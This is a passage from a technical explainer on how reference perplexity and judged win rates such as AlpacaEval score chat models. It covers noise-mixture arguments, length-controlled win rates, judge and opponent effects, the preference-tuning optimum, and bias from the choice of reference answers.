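Reversing the roles of model and writer gives the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's answers. It penalizes the model for answers the writer would never give, but only slightly for leaving out answers the writer would give. Franca and Tong use this contrast to explain why generative perplexity rewards repetition. A judged win rate also depends on what the model writes, but a judge compares the quality of answers rather than computing a divergence.

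### A model that produces noise 99% of the time

A model can be useless almost every time and still have nearly the best possible perplexity. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, set out the argument for images and credit it to earlier work by van den Oord and Joni Dambre. It works equally well for text. Take a good language model g and a source of random tokens r, and mix them:

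p(y | x) = 0.01 × g(y | x) + 0.99 × r(y | x)

Samples from the mixture are noise 99% of the time. But the mixture gives every reference at least 1% of the probability that g gives it, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, lower. This limit applies to the whole answer, however long it is, whereas perplexity averages over tokens. If g has a perplexity of 5.00, the mixture's perplexity can be no higher than this:

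| Tokens in the answer | Highest possible perplexity of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.92 |
| 50 | 5.48 |
| 300 | 5.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 |

Nearly all the loss falls on the first token. Suppose g gives that token a probability of 0.2 and r chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens. The mixture gives it a probability of about 0.002, so the loss is high. Once the evaluator feeds in that token, the text is about 99% likely to have come from g, because r would rarely have chosen it. From then on, the mixture predicts almost exactly as g does. When the mixture writes its own answer, it isn't given a sensible first token, and it usually produces noise from start to finish.

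The argument works for any kind of bad answer. Suppose a chatbot refused half of all harmless requests but otherwise matched a good model. Its loss would be at most ln 2 nats higher per reference answer, which on a 300-token answer would raise perplexity from 5.00 to 5.01. A judge would see it refuse half of those requests. An evaluator who reports the loss on the first few tokens separately is more likely to notice such a problem, because that is where good and bad answers diverge.

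The argument proves that good perplexity doesn't guarantee good answers. It doesn't show that real language models fail this often without a visible effect on perplexity, because nobody trains a model by mixing it with noise. Supervised fine-tuning would quickly remove the noise, since doing so would raise the log-likelihood of every answer by up to 4.61 nats. In trained models, likelihood and quality may well improve together. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which image models with higher likelihoods tended to produce samples that fooled people more often. But all those models had been trained to maximize likelihood, and the correlation might disappear for models trained towards other goals. This matters for chat models, because developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning.

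The mixture still gives a good answer 1% of the time, so a user who sampled 300 answers would have a 95% chance of getting at least one from g, and could use it if there were a reliable way to pick it out. Chen and colleagues develop this idea, which they call coverage. They measure the share of the writer's answers to which the model gives less than roughly 1/N of the probability the writer gives them. If that share is small, drawing about N answers and keeping the best will usually work almost as well as asking the writer.

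They prove that a low KL divergence guarantees good coverage:

share of poorly covered answers ≤ KL divergence ÷ (ln N − 1)

The guarantee is weak for long answers because the KL divergence of a whole answer tends to grow with its length. A model whose perplexity is only 3.4% above the floor has a divergence of 10 nats on a 300-token answer. N would then have to be about 10⁴⁴ to guarantee that at most 10% of answers are poorly covered. Actual coverage can be far better than this bound. In a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence grew with problem length while coverage did not, and that further training could lower KL divergence but make coverage worse. Perplexity is therefore an imperfect guide even in its most favourable use, where somebody samples many answers and picks the best.

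### Good answers with a poor score

The reverse failure, in which a model gives good outputs but has poor perplexity, is easier to produce. Theis and colleagues describe a lookup table that stores training images and returns one at random. The images look perfect, but the table gives new images almost no probability. Similarly, a text program that stores one excellent answer to each prompt could satisfy every user, but its reference perplexity would be infinite unless every stored answer matched the reference exactly.

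Lowering the temperature has a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose a writer chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model matches this exactly. Its perplexity is 1.65. At a temperature of 0.5, its probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and its perplexity rises to 1.85. The answers become more typical of the writer, and many readers would prefer them, but the less common answers are now rarer than in the writer's own text.

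Hashimoto and colleagues measured this trade-off. For each task, they collected 100 human sentences and 100 model sentences and asked 20 crowd-workers to rate how typical each sentence was. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a person or the model wrote a sentence, using the sentence's average rating and its length-normalized log-probability under the model. Their score, HUSE, is twice the classifier's error rate. It is near 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right. Repeating the test with the human ratings alone gives a quality score, and the drop from that score to HUSE measures the model's lack of diversity.

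| Task | Temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing news headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Writing news headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Replying to Reddit comments | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Replying to Reddit comments | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

By human ratings alone, the lower temperature was a large improvement, but the log-probabilities showed that the model had become much less likely to produce many of the human sentences. For example, it gave an extremely low probability to the human-written headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and manager. The model's own headline got the same average rating, 4.3, so the ratings could not reveal how unlikely the model was to write the human one.

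At a temperature of 1.0, the model produced a headline about vaccines that were "effective against go-it-alone study". Raters gave it 2.6, compared with 4.3 for the human headline. Such sentences would barely affect perplexity on the human headlines, because they take up little of the model's probability. Likelihood therefore misses poor quality that human ratings detect, though human ratings miss a lack of diversity.

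These were small models from before 2020 writing single sentences, and the raters judged typicality rather than helpfulness, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current chatbots. The problem with temperature still applies. Hashimoto and colleagues criticize papers that report perplexity for the full distribution alongside human ratings of text produced with a different setting, because readers may conclude that a single system is both diverse and good when the two numbers describe different systems. An evaluator who reports reference perplexity at a temperature of 1 and a win rate at a temperature of 0 makes the same mistake.

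In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) object that likelihood merges different failures into one score. As one remedy, they propose measuring separately how many generated samples look real and how much of the real data the model covers. For a chatbot, this would require many answers per prompt from both the model and the writer, but most test sets have only one from the writer.

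### Confident mistakes

The examples so far involve requests with several good answers. Perplexity can also mislead when only one answer is correct. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and the numbers it uses to represent positions in the text stay within fixed bounds. Most current models meet this condition.
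- It always outputs the most probable token.
- Its probabilities never fall all the way to zero.
- There is an infinite string of which it can copy every opening stretch correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

Under these conditions, for every large enough length, the model copies some other string of that length wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is at most slightly above −log(1 − γ). If the model assigns probability 1 to every bit in the original string, its log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer, so its perplexity approaches the perfect score of 1.

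The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). In such a Transformer, changing a small enough fraction of a prompt, while keeping its last token, changes the output probabilities only slightly. If we flip one bit of a very long string that the model copies well, the model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit is large but limited, so averaging over thousands of bits makes it negligible. With 1,000 bits, if the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million and each of the others 0.999, the perplexity is 1.015.

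Veličković and colleagues condition each prediction on the model's own output, whereas reference perplexity conditions it on the correct text. This matters little to the argument because the two texts differ in only one bit. They also tested Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on a long row of zeros and on the same row ending in a one. As the rows got longer, the model became much less likely to copy the final one, while its log-perplexities on the two rows moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

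The theorem shows that such strings exist, but it doesn't show that they are common in a test set or directly establish which of two models would have the better average score. Long chatbot answers can contain the same kind of error, though. If a reference gives a medicine dose in one of its 300 tokens, a model that is confidently wrong about the dose may have lower perplexity than a model that is right about it but slightly worse at predicting the surrounding prose.

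Veličković and colleagues also show how confidence can reverse a ranking. They consider a model that chooses between two options, is right with frequency a and always gives its choice a probability of c:

log-perplexity = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.88. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53, because each mistake adds 4.61 nats to its total loss. It would need to be right about 86% of the time to match the first model's perplexity. This ranking is correct as an estimate of divergence from the target, since a model that is right 80% of the time shouldn't be 99% sure. But the second model is better for someone who only sees the chosen option.

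To see how often this happens in training, they trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the training lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity ranked the copies well. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy, which was also among the most confident, had one of the worst perplexities. Perplexity is thus most trustworthy when the references resemble the training data and the models are about equally well calibrated. An evaluator who suspects that overconfidence explains a gap in perplexity can choose the best temperature for each model on a separate set of references, then check whether the gap remains.

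## How a judged win rate is computed and what it rewards

A win rate, unlike reference perplexity, depends on what the tested model writes. According to the documentation for *AlpacaEval*, version 2 of the benchmark works as follows:

1. Have the tested model write one answer to each of the 805 prompts.
2. Pair each answer with the stored baseline answer from GPT-4 Preview.
3. Randomise the order in which the judge will see the two answers.
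4. Show the judge, also GPT-4 Preview by default, the prompt and both answers, and ask for a single token that names the better one.
5. Read the probability the judge gives to the tested model's answer being better. If the two answers are identical, record 0.5.
6. Average the 805 probabilities. This is the win rate.
7. Compute the standard error.

Using the judge's probability keeps information that a win-or-loss verdict would discard. If the judge gives the tested model's answer a 0.55 probability of winning on every prompt, the win rate is 55%, but counting each prompt as a win or a loss would give 100%. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists both kinds of win rate among the benchmark's official outputs and calls the one based on counting wins the discrete win rate.

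The software randomises the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. It derives the order from the prompt, so every tested model's answer to that prompt appears in the same position. Any advantage from position averages out over many prompts but remains on each one. Judging each pair in both orders is more thorough but takes twice as many judgments. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o judge answers to the AlpacaEval prompts in both orders, and GPT-4o's choice changed with the order in 58.3% of cases.

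The standard error comes from the spread of the preferences over N prompts:

standard error = √( Σ (preference − win rate)² ÷ (N − 1) ) ÷ √N

For 805 prompts with win-or-loss verdicts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Using probabilities instead of win-or-loss verdicts usually gives a smaller standard error because they are less extreme than zeros and ones.

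The standard error accounts for the choice of prompts and the randomness of sampling one answer to each, but not for the choice of judge or opponent, or for chance differences between training runs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tuned two small open models and found that changing only the learning rate moved win rates by 5 to 10 points.

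### Adjusting for length

Judges also favour long answers. GPT-4 Preview's win rate against its own stored answers is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues told the model to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

Their solution is a logistic regression that estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. For tested model m, baseline b and prompt x, it predicts the judge's preference:

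preference = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d ÷ s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside it stand for the model, the length and the instruction:

- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline answer, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ measures how much extra length helps. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long adds little.
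- γ_x measures how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much the model's results depend on that difficulty.

The length-controlled win rate sets the length term to zero and averages what remains:

length-controlled win rate = average of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ) over all prompts

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted preference is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Removing the length term lowers the preference to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model goes from winning to losing because the regression attributes its advantage to length.

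Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each prompt once, from all the models on the leaderboard. The software then fits the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the older scores. As with an ordinary win rate, a baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%.

A developer could exploit the regression by cutting every weak answer down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the weak results to length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this trick produced a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, although the raw win rate was 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

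For models that answer normally, the adjustment makes the score much less sensitive to a request for shorter or longer answers:

| Model | Raw win rate, from concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, from concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (11/06) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (06/13) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
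| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% |

It also changed the leaderboard. The June version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. Several preference-tuned open models that wrote longer answers than the baseline fell eight places.

The adjustment assumes that we want to compare models as if their answers were equally long, but some long answers are better because they contain more. Human annotators also tend to prefer longer answers. In the human data behind *AlpacaEval*, always picking the longer answer matched the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, close to the 65.7% for a single annotator. The developers suspect that this partly reflects how they collected the annotations. The adjusted score is also less certain for a model whose answers are nearly always much longer than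 the baseline's, because the regression has few answers of equal length to use and has to extrapolate.

Tsai and colleagues also warn that the standard error the software prints for a length-controlled win rate measures only how well the regression fits. It was at most 0.26 points in their runs, but it ignores the sampling error from having 805 prompts, so it can't show whether two models differ.

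### Agreement with human rankings

Dubois and colleagues checked the adjustment against Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They compared the rankings of 38 models using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. (The benchmark's documentation sometimes gives the first figure as 0.93.) The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance, and the results in the table above are stronger evidence for length control.

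These correlations have not held up for newer models. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 23 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. They also used a version of the Arena ranking that adjusts for style:

| | Dubois and colleagues, 38 models | Liu and colleagues, 23 models | Liu and colleagues, style-controlled Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 0.839 | 0.761 |
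| Length-controlled win rate | 0.98 | 0.815 | 0.746 |

Length control no longer helped, and some of the errors were large. Qwen 2 72B had a length-controlled win rate of 48.7%, compared with 39.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, though Arena ranked Qwen 73rd and Llama 22nd. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to tell apart. The two sets of models differ, so the fall in correlation can't be attributed to age alone. But IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers follow formatting instructions, reached a correlation of 0.919 with the style-controlled ranking on the same 23 models.

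Developers often use AlpacaEval to choose among versions of one model, which is harder than ranking different companies' models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared nine DPO settings for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval's ranking correlated negatively (−0.17 to −0.42) with the rankings from three other chat evaluations, which agreed closely with one another. At two other model sizes, AlpacaEval's correlations with the same evaluations ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. Nine settings is a small sample, but the result is a reason to worry about choosing a version by AlpacaEval alone. *LSC-DPO* (2026) found a similar conflict when it retested published models with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every preference-tuned version scored below the supervised fine-tuned model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, although preference tuning had appeared to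 help on AlpacaEval 2.

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the public leaderboard was last updated in December 2024 and has no models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark for preference-tuning experiments on small models, but their setups differ. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the original GPT-4 judge. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the prompts but uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and each model's untuned version as its opponent. EvalScope reports only the raw win rate. Two results labeled "AlpacaEval" are therefore not necessarily comparable.

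### One opponent and one judge

A win rate estimates how often one judge would prefer the model's answers to those of one opponent, at the sampling settings used for the test. Changing the opponent or the judge can change the number greatly. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), one tuned version of Mistral 7B has a win rate of 94% on AlpacaEval 1 but a raw win rate of 18% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different opponent and judge.

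The choice of opponent can also affect how models rank. Tsai and colleagues compared each model with two opponents, using GPT-4o as the judge both times. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, and another with one round of Direct Nash Optimization, which applies DPO to comparisons of the model's own fresh answers. Against GPT-4o, the DPO version had the lower length-controlled win rate, 37.0% to 39.0%. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it had the higher one, 66.4% to 61.4%. The two-point gap could be noise, but a developer who saw only one of these comparisons might have chosen a different method than one who saw only the other.

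Even with a perfectly consistent judge, a model can have a higher win rate against the baseline than another model and still lose most direct comparisons with it, because a win rate ignores the margin of each win. Suppose the baseline's answers all have a quality of 5. Model A's answers have a quality of 6 on 60% of prompts and 1 on the rest. Model B's have a quality of 9 on half the prompts and 4 on the rest, independently of A's. Model A has the higher win rate against the baseline, 60% to 50%, but model B would beat it in 70% of direct comparisons.

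Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of opponent matters. They used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0 and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which rises with the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and is 1 when they agree on every pair. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent gave a τ about 0.19 higher than the worst. When every model was compared with every other, the best of five judges gave a τ 0.18 higher than the worst.

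The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines, and the same was true on AlpacaEval. OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 Arena-Hard prompts, so those prompts were little help in ranking the others. AlpacaEval's baseline dates from 2023 and is now too weak. A current leading model would probably beat it on most prompts, leaving few that could separate that model from its rivals.

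These uninformative prompts also increase the number of prompts needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider two models, one of which does better on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts against the opponent differ. They calculate that an evaluator needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the models get the same verdict on many other prompts, the whole test must have 1,012 prompts with the most informative opponent and 1,372 with o3. AlpacaEval has 805, though the calculation doesn't apply to it exactly because it uses probabilities, which preserve more detail than verdicts. Far fewer prompts are enough for models that differ widely. AlpacaEval's developers found that 150 could separate 74 of 78 pairs in version 1, where win rates ranged from 15% to 95%.

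### Three possible answers

A win rate depends only on the answers the model gives, so it need not reward variety. Let r(y) be the probability that the judge prefers answer y to the opponent's answer. For one prompt, the expected win rate is

expected win rate = Σ p(y | x) × r(y), summed over all answers y

where p is the tested model's distribution at the sampling settings in use. This average is highest when the model puts all its probability on whichever answer has the highest r. Reference perplexity is lowest when the model matches the writer's probabilities, which makes the forward KL divergence zero.

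Suppose a writer gives answers A, B and C to a prompt with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The judge always prefers A to B and B to C, and counts identical answers as half a win. If the writer is also the opponent, answer A wins half of the time that the writer gives A and all of the time otherwise, so r(A) is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.75. In the same way, r(B) is 0.35 and r(C) is 0.10. The table compares five models, one of which usually gives an answer D that the judge prefers to all the others but the writer never gives:

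| Model's probabilities | Answer-level perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.20 | 2.80 | 50% |
| One third each | 3.00 | 40% |
| A 0.98, B 0.01, C 0.01 | 10.1 | 74% |
| A 0.01, B 0.01, C 0.98 | 40.0 | 11% |
| A 0.01, B 0.01, C 0.01, D 0.97 | 100 | 98% |

The model that matches the writer has the best perplexity and an even win rate. The model that nearly always gives A wins far more often, but its perplexity is much worse because it gives B and C too little probability. Both scores correctly rank the model that spreads its probability evenly below the one that matches the writer. They disagree most about the last two models. The one that gives the excellent new answer has a worse perplexity than the one that nearly always gives the writer's worst answer, but a higher win rate.

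Answer-level perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on a whole answer, without dividing by the number of tokens. If each answer had 100 tokens, averaging over tokens would narrow the gap between the models, giving perplexities of 1.010 for the matching model and 1.023 for the model that nearly always gives A.

The win rates in the table assume that the models sample at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, the model that matches the writer and the one that gives A 98% of the time would both give A every time. Both would then have a win rate of 75%, although their full distributions and perplexities would differ as much as before. Temperature zero raises the win rate here only because the writer's most common answer is also the judge's favourite. If the judge ranked C over B over A, always giving A would lower the win rate to 25%.

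If the judge had no preference among the three answers, a model would have a win rate of 50% however it divided the probability among them. A model that always suggested the same weekend activity would score as well as one that varied its suggestions, even though a user who asked several times for new ideas would notice the difference.

### The optimum of preference tuning

Preference tuning moves a model towards answers with a high r. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model p₀, which is often the result of supervised fine-tuning. If r is the reward, training tries to maximise

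Σ p(y | x) × r(y) − β × Σ p(y | x) × log( p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x) )

The second sum is the KL divergence from the tuned model to the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp( r(y) ÷ β ) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β × log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from p to p*. The first part doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

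Tsai and colleagues use this result with r defined as the expected win rate against the current model's own answers. The three-answer example has the same form if the starting model matches the writer. Tuning then gives:

| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | Answer-level perplexity | Win rate against the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 2.80 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.725, 0.196, 0.079 | 3.18 | 62.0% |
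| 0.2 | 0.912, 0.074, 0.014 | 5.36 | 71.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.989, 0.011, 0.001 | 17.3 | 74.5% |

A weak push towards the judge's favourite answer raises the win rate by 12 points and barely changes the perplexity. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the win rate by only 3.4 points more but more than triples the perplexity. The win rate cannot exceed 75%, which a model scores by always giving A, while the perplexity grows without limit as the probabilities of B and C approach zero.

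Perplexity always rises in this example because the starting model matches the writer perfectly, which no real model does. If the starting model instead gives each answer a probability of one third, tuning with a β of 0.5 raises the win rate from 40% to 54% and lowers the perplexity from 3.00 to 2.84. Both scores improve because the starting model gave A too low a probability, and tuning raises it. With a β of 0.2, the win rate reaches 68%, but the perplexity rises to 4.10 because the model now gives A a higher probability than the writer does. Both scores can therefore improve early in training, after which the perplexity can worsen while the win rate keeps rising.

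The formula also shows that tuning mostly reweights answers the starting model already gives. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. If the starting model gave the excellent answer D a probability of one in a million, a β of 0.1 would multiply D's probability relative to A's by only about 12, and the tuned model would still almost never write D.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Tsai and colleagues replaced exact preferences with GPT-4o's ratings of a few sampled answers per prompt, and kept only pairs with clearly different ratings. Even the exact method guarantees improvement only over the model's previous version, as judged by the preferences used in training, so win rates against other opponents may not rise. Between the second and third rounds of training, the length-controlled win rate of their Mistral 7B model rose from 13.6% to 18.4% against GPT-4o but fell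 from 38.7% to 38.2% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

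## How the choice of reference answers biases the score

Reference perplexity doesn't require an opponent or a judge, as a win rate does, but it depends on who wrote the reference answers. Two careful writers can give the same advice in different words, and a model may predict one answer much better than the other. The choice of writer biases the comparison between models only when it helps some models more than others.

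### Human and model-written references

Language models usually predict other models' answers better than people's. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found this while investigating why fine-tuning on model-written answers often works better than fine-tuning on human ones. They took questions that already had human solutions and collected answers to them from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then measured the perplexity of each set under two small open models:

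| Task | Scoring model | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | 4.54 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 13B | 3.27 | 2.30 | 2.04 |
| Algebra (MATH) | Mistral 7B | 5.83 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Algebra (MATH) | Llama 2 13B | 5.15 | 2.59 | 2.33 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | Mistral 7B | 51.3 | 6.35 | 4.02 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | Llama 2 13B | 11.96 | 5.33 | 3.51 |

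GPT-4's answers also had lower perplexity than human ones on two coding tasks. One of these, HumanEval, had the smallest relative gap, with Mistral's perplexity 17% lower on GPT-4's programs than on the human ones (4.71 versus 5.69).

On the algebra problems, Llama had lower perplexity than Mistral on the human solutions but higher perplexity on GPT-4's and Claude's. The two tokenizers split these answers into almost the same number of tokens, so tokenization doesn't explain the reversal. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral solved 18.5% of the algebra problems and Llama 12.5%, so the model-written references gave the better ranking here. But on GSM8K, Llama had the lower perplexity on all three writers' solutions, although Mistral solved more of the problems (41.3% to 35.0%).

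A writer with predictable habits lowers the entropy part of the loss for every model, so low perplexity doesn't make model-written answers a better target. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) provides evidence that AI prose is more predictable to models in general. Van Nuenen had three models improve 300 personal narratives while preserving their meaning, then scored the originals and the rewrites with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's versions, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rewrites were easier to predict even though their vocabulary was more varied. GPT-2 is too old to have learned from any of these models, so similarity between the scoring model and the rewriting models can't explain the drop. The effect was small for Gemini, though, and the texts were stories rather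 than answers to requests.

Human and model-written answers also differ in format and length, which have little to do with who wrote them. The human GSM8K solutions repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, which chatbots don't normally do. The human explanations in ECQA average 74 tokens, compared with 177 for GPT-4's. A model's involvement also doesn't guarantee a low perplexity. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 restate the human GSM8K solutions in its own words, Mistral's perplexity rose slightly, from 4.54 to 4.77, while Claude's restatements lowered it to 2.90.

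Human references don't tie the target to one company's model, but they may be noisier targets for a score that depends on exact wording. Lyu and colleagues tried choosing the better of two answers by its similarity to a reference, measured using either word overlap or embeddings (numerical representations of the texts). With both measures, the choices matched people's preferences more often when the references came from GPT-4 Turbo than when humans wrote them. The researchers attribute this to the style that models share. Model-written references may help reference perplexity in the same way, but they would also reward that style.

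### Models that resemble the reference writer

Supervised fine-tuning on a writer's answers lowers a model's loss on that writer's style as well as on the content. For example, Alpaca was fine-tuned on answers from text-davinci-003, which also wrote the stored answers in the first version of AlpacaEval. We should therefore expect Alpaca to have a lower perplexity on those stored answers than an equally capable model trained on human demonstrations.

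Ren and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how large such an advantage can be. They had Mistral and Llama draft answers to the same questions, and GPT-4 corrected the wrong drafts with as few changes as possible. These are the average perplexities over five tasks:

| Source of the references | Mistral 7B's perplexity | Llama 2 13B's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's drafts, corrected by GPT-4 | 2.47 | 3.32 |
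| Llama's drafts, corrected by GPT-4 | 3.51 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4 alone | 3.81 | 3.58 |

Each of the two models beats the other on reference answers made from its own drafts, so an evaluator could make either one look better by choosing whose drafts to use. This is an extreme case, because a model will match its own answers more closely than a model trained on them will. The smaller bias from such training could still decide a close comparison.

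Acceptable answers from different sources also differ in probability when the tested model wrote none of them. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, used this to choose training data. Their method, GRAPE, gathers several answers to each instruction and keeps the one to which the untuned model gives the highest probability. They applied it to 350,400 instructions with about 1.03 million answers from the public training data of two families of open models. For comparison, they also trained on randomly chosen answers and on the least probable ones. Throughout training, Llama 3.1 8B's loss was lowest on the most probable answers and highest on the least probable. All three sets used the same instructions, so the difference came from the answers. Some of the difference may reflect answer quality, since Zhang and colleagues did no extra filtering.

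Paraphrases separate wording from content more cleanly. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the two versions of each answer by perplexity. On GSM8K, Mistral's average perplexity was 2.20 for the more predictable versions and 5.58 for the less predictable ones. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4's answers and the human solutions. Sorting the versions after scoring them exaggerates the gap, but the result shows how much the score can change when the meaning is supposed to stay the same.

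### A better answer with a different opening

Suppose a user asks, "Can I put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher?" and the reference is "No, wash it by hand." Model A usually writes exactly that, while Model B usually writes, "Wash it by hand and dry it straight away, because a dishwasher strips the protective coating and the iron will rust." Most users would probably prefer B's answer because it adds a reason and a useful extra step.

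For simplicity, let each word of the reference be one token and ignore the punctuation:

| Word in the reference | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| wash | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| it | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| by | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| hand | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Perplexity | 1.33 | 2.53 |

Model B predicts every word of the reference answer after the first better than model A does, but its perplexity is almost twice as high because it gives the first word, "No", a low probability. That probability is low because model B's answers normally start with the advice, not because they say the pan can go in the dishwasher.

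The opening affects perplexity less in a longer reference. With 300 tokens, the same difference on the first word would raise B's perplexity relative to A's by only 1.2%. But a habit affects many prompts in the same direction, so adding prompts doesn't average it out. An unfamiliar format can raise perplexity more than an opening does, because its formatting marks recur throughout the reference.

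### Length and predictable text

Perplexity is an average per token, so a writer can lower it by adding text that is easy to predict. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human GSM8K solutions into detailed steps while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. The average length rose from 129 to 315 tokens, and Mistral's perplexity fell from 4.54 to 2.59. At those averages, the total loss on an answer rose from roughly 195 to 300 nats, so Mistral would be less likely to produce the whole expanded solution than the original, despite its lower perplexity.

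Repetition also lowers perplexity. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, compared answer styles on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Mistral had a perplexity of 6.28 on direct answers and 4.55 on deliberately redundant ones, although it was unlikely to write so redundantly itself.

Predictable text also hides differences in knowledge. Suppose two models assign the same probability to every token of a reference except the one that answers the question. The first model assigns that token a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.01. The second model's perplexity is then 57% higher if the reference has 10 tokens, but only 1.5% higher if it has 300.

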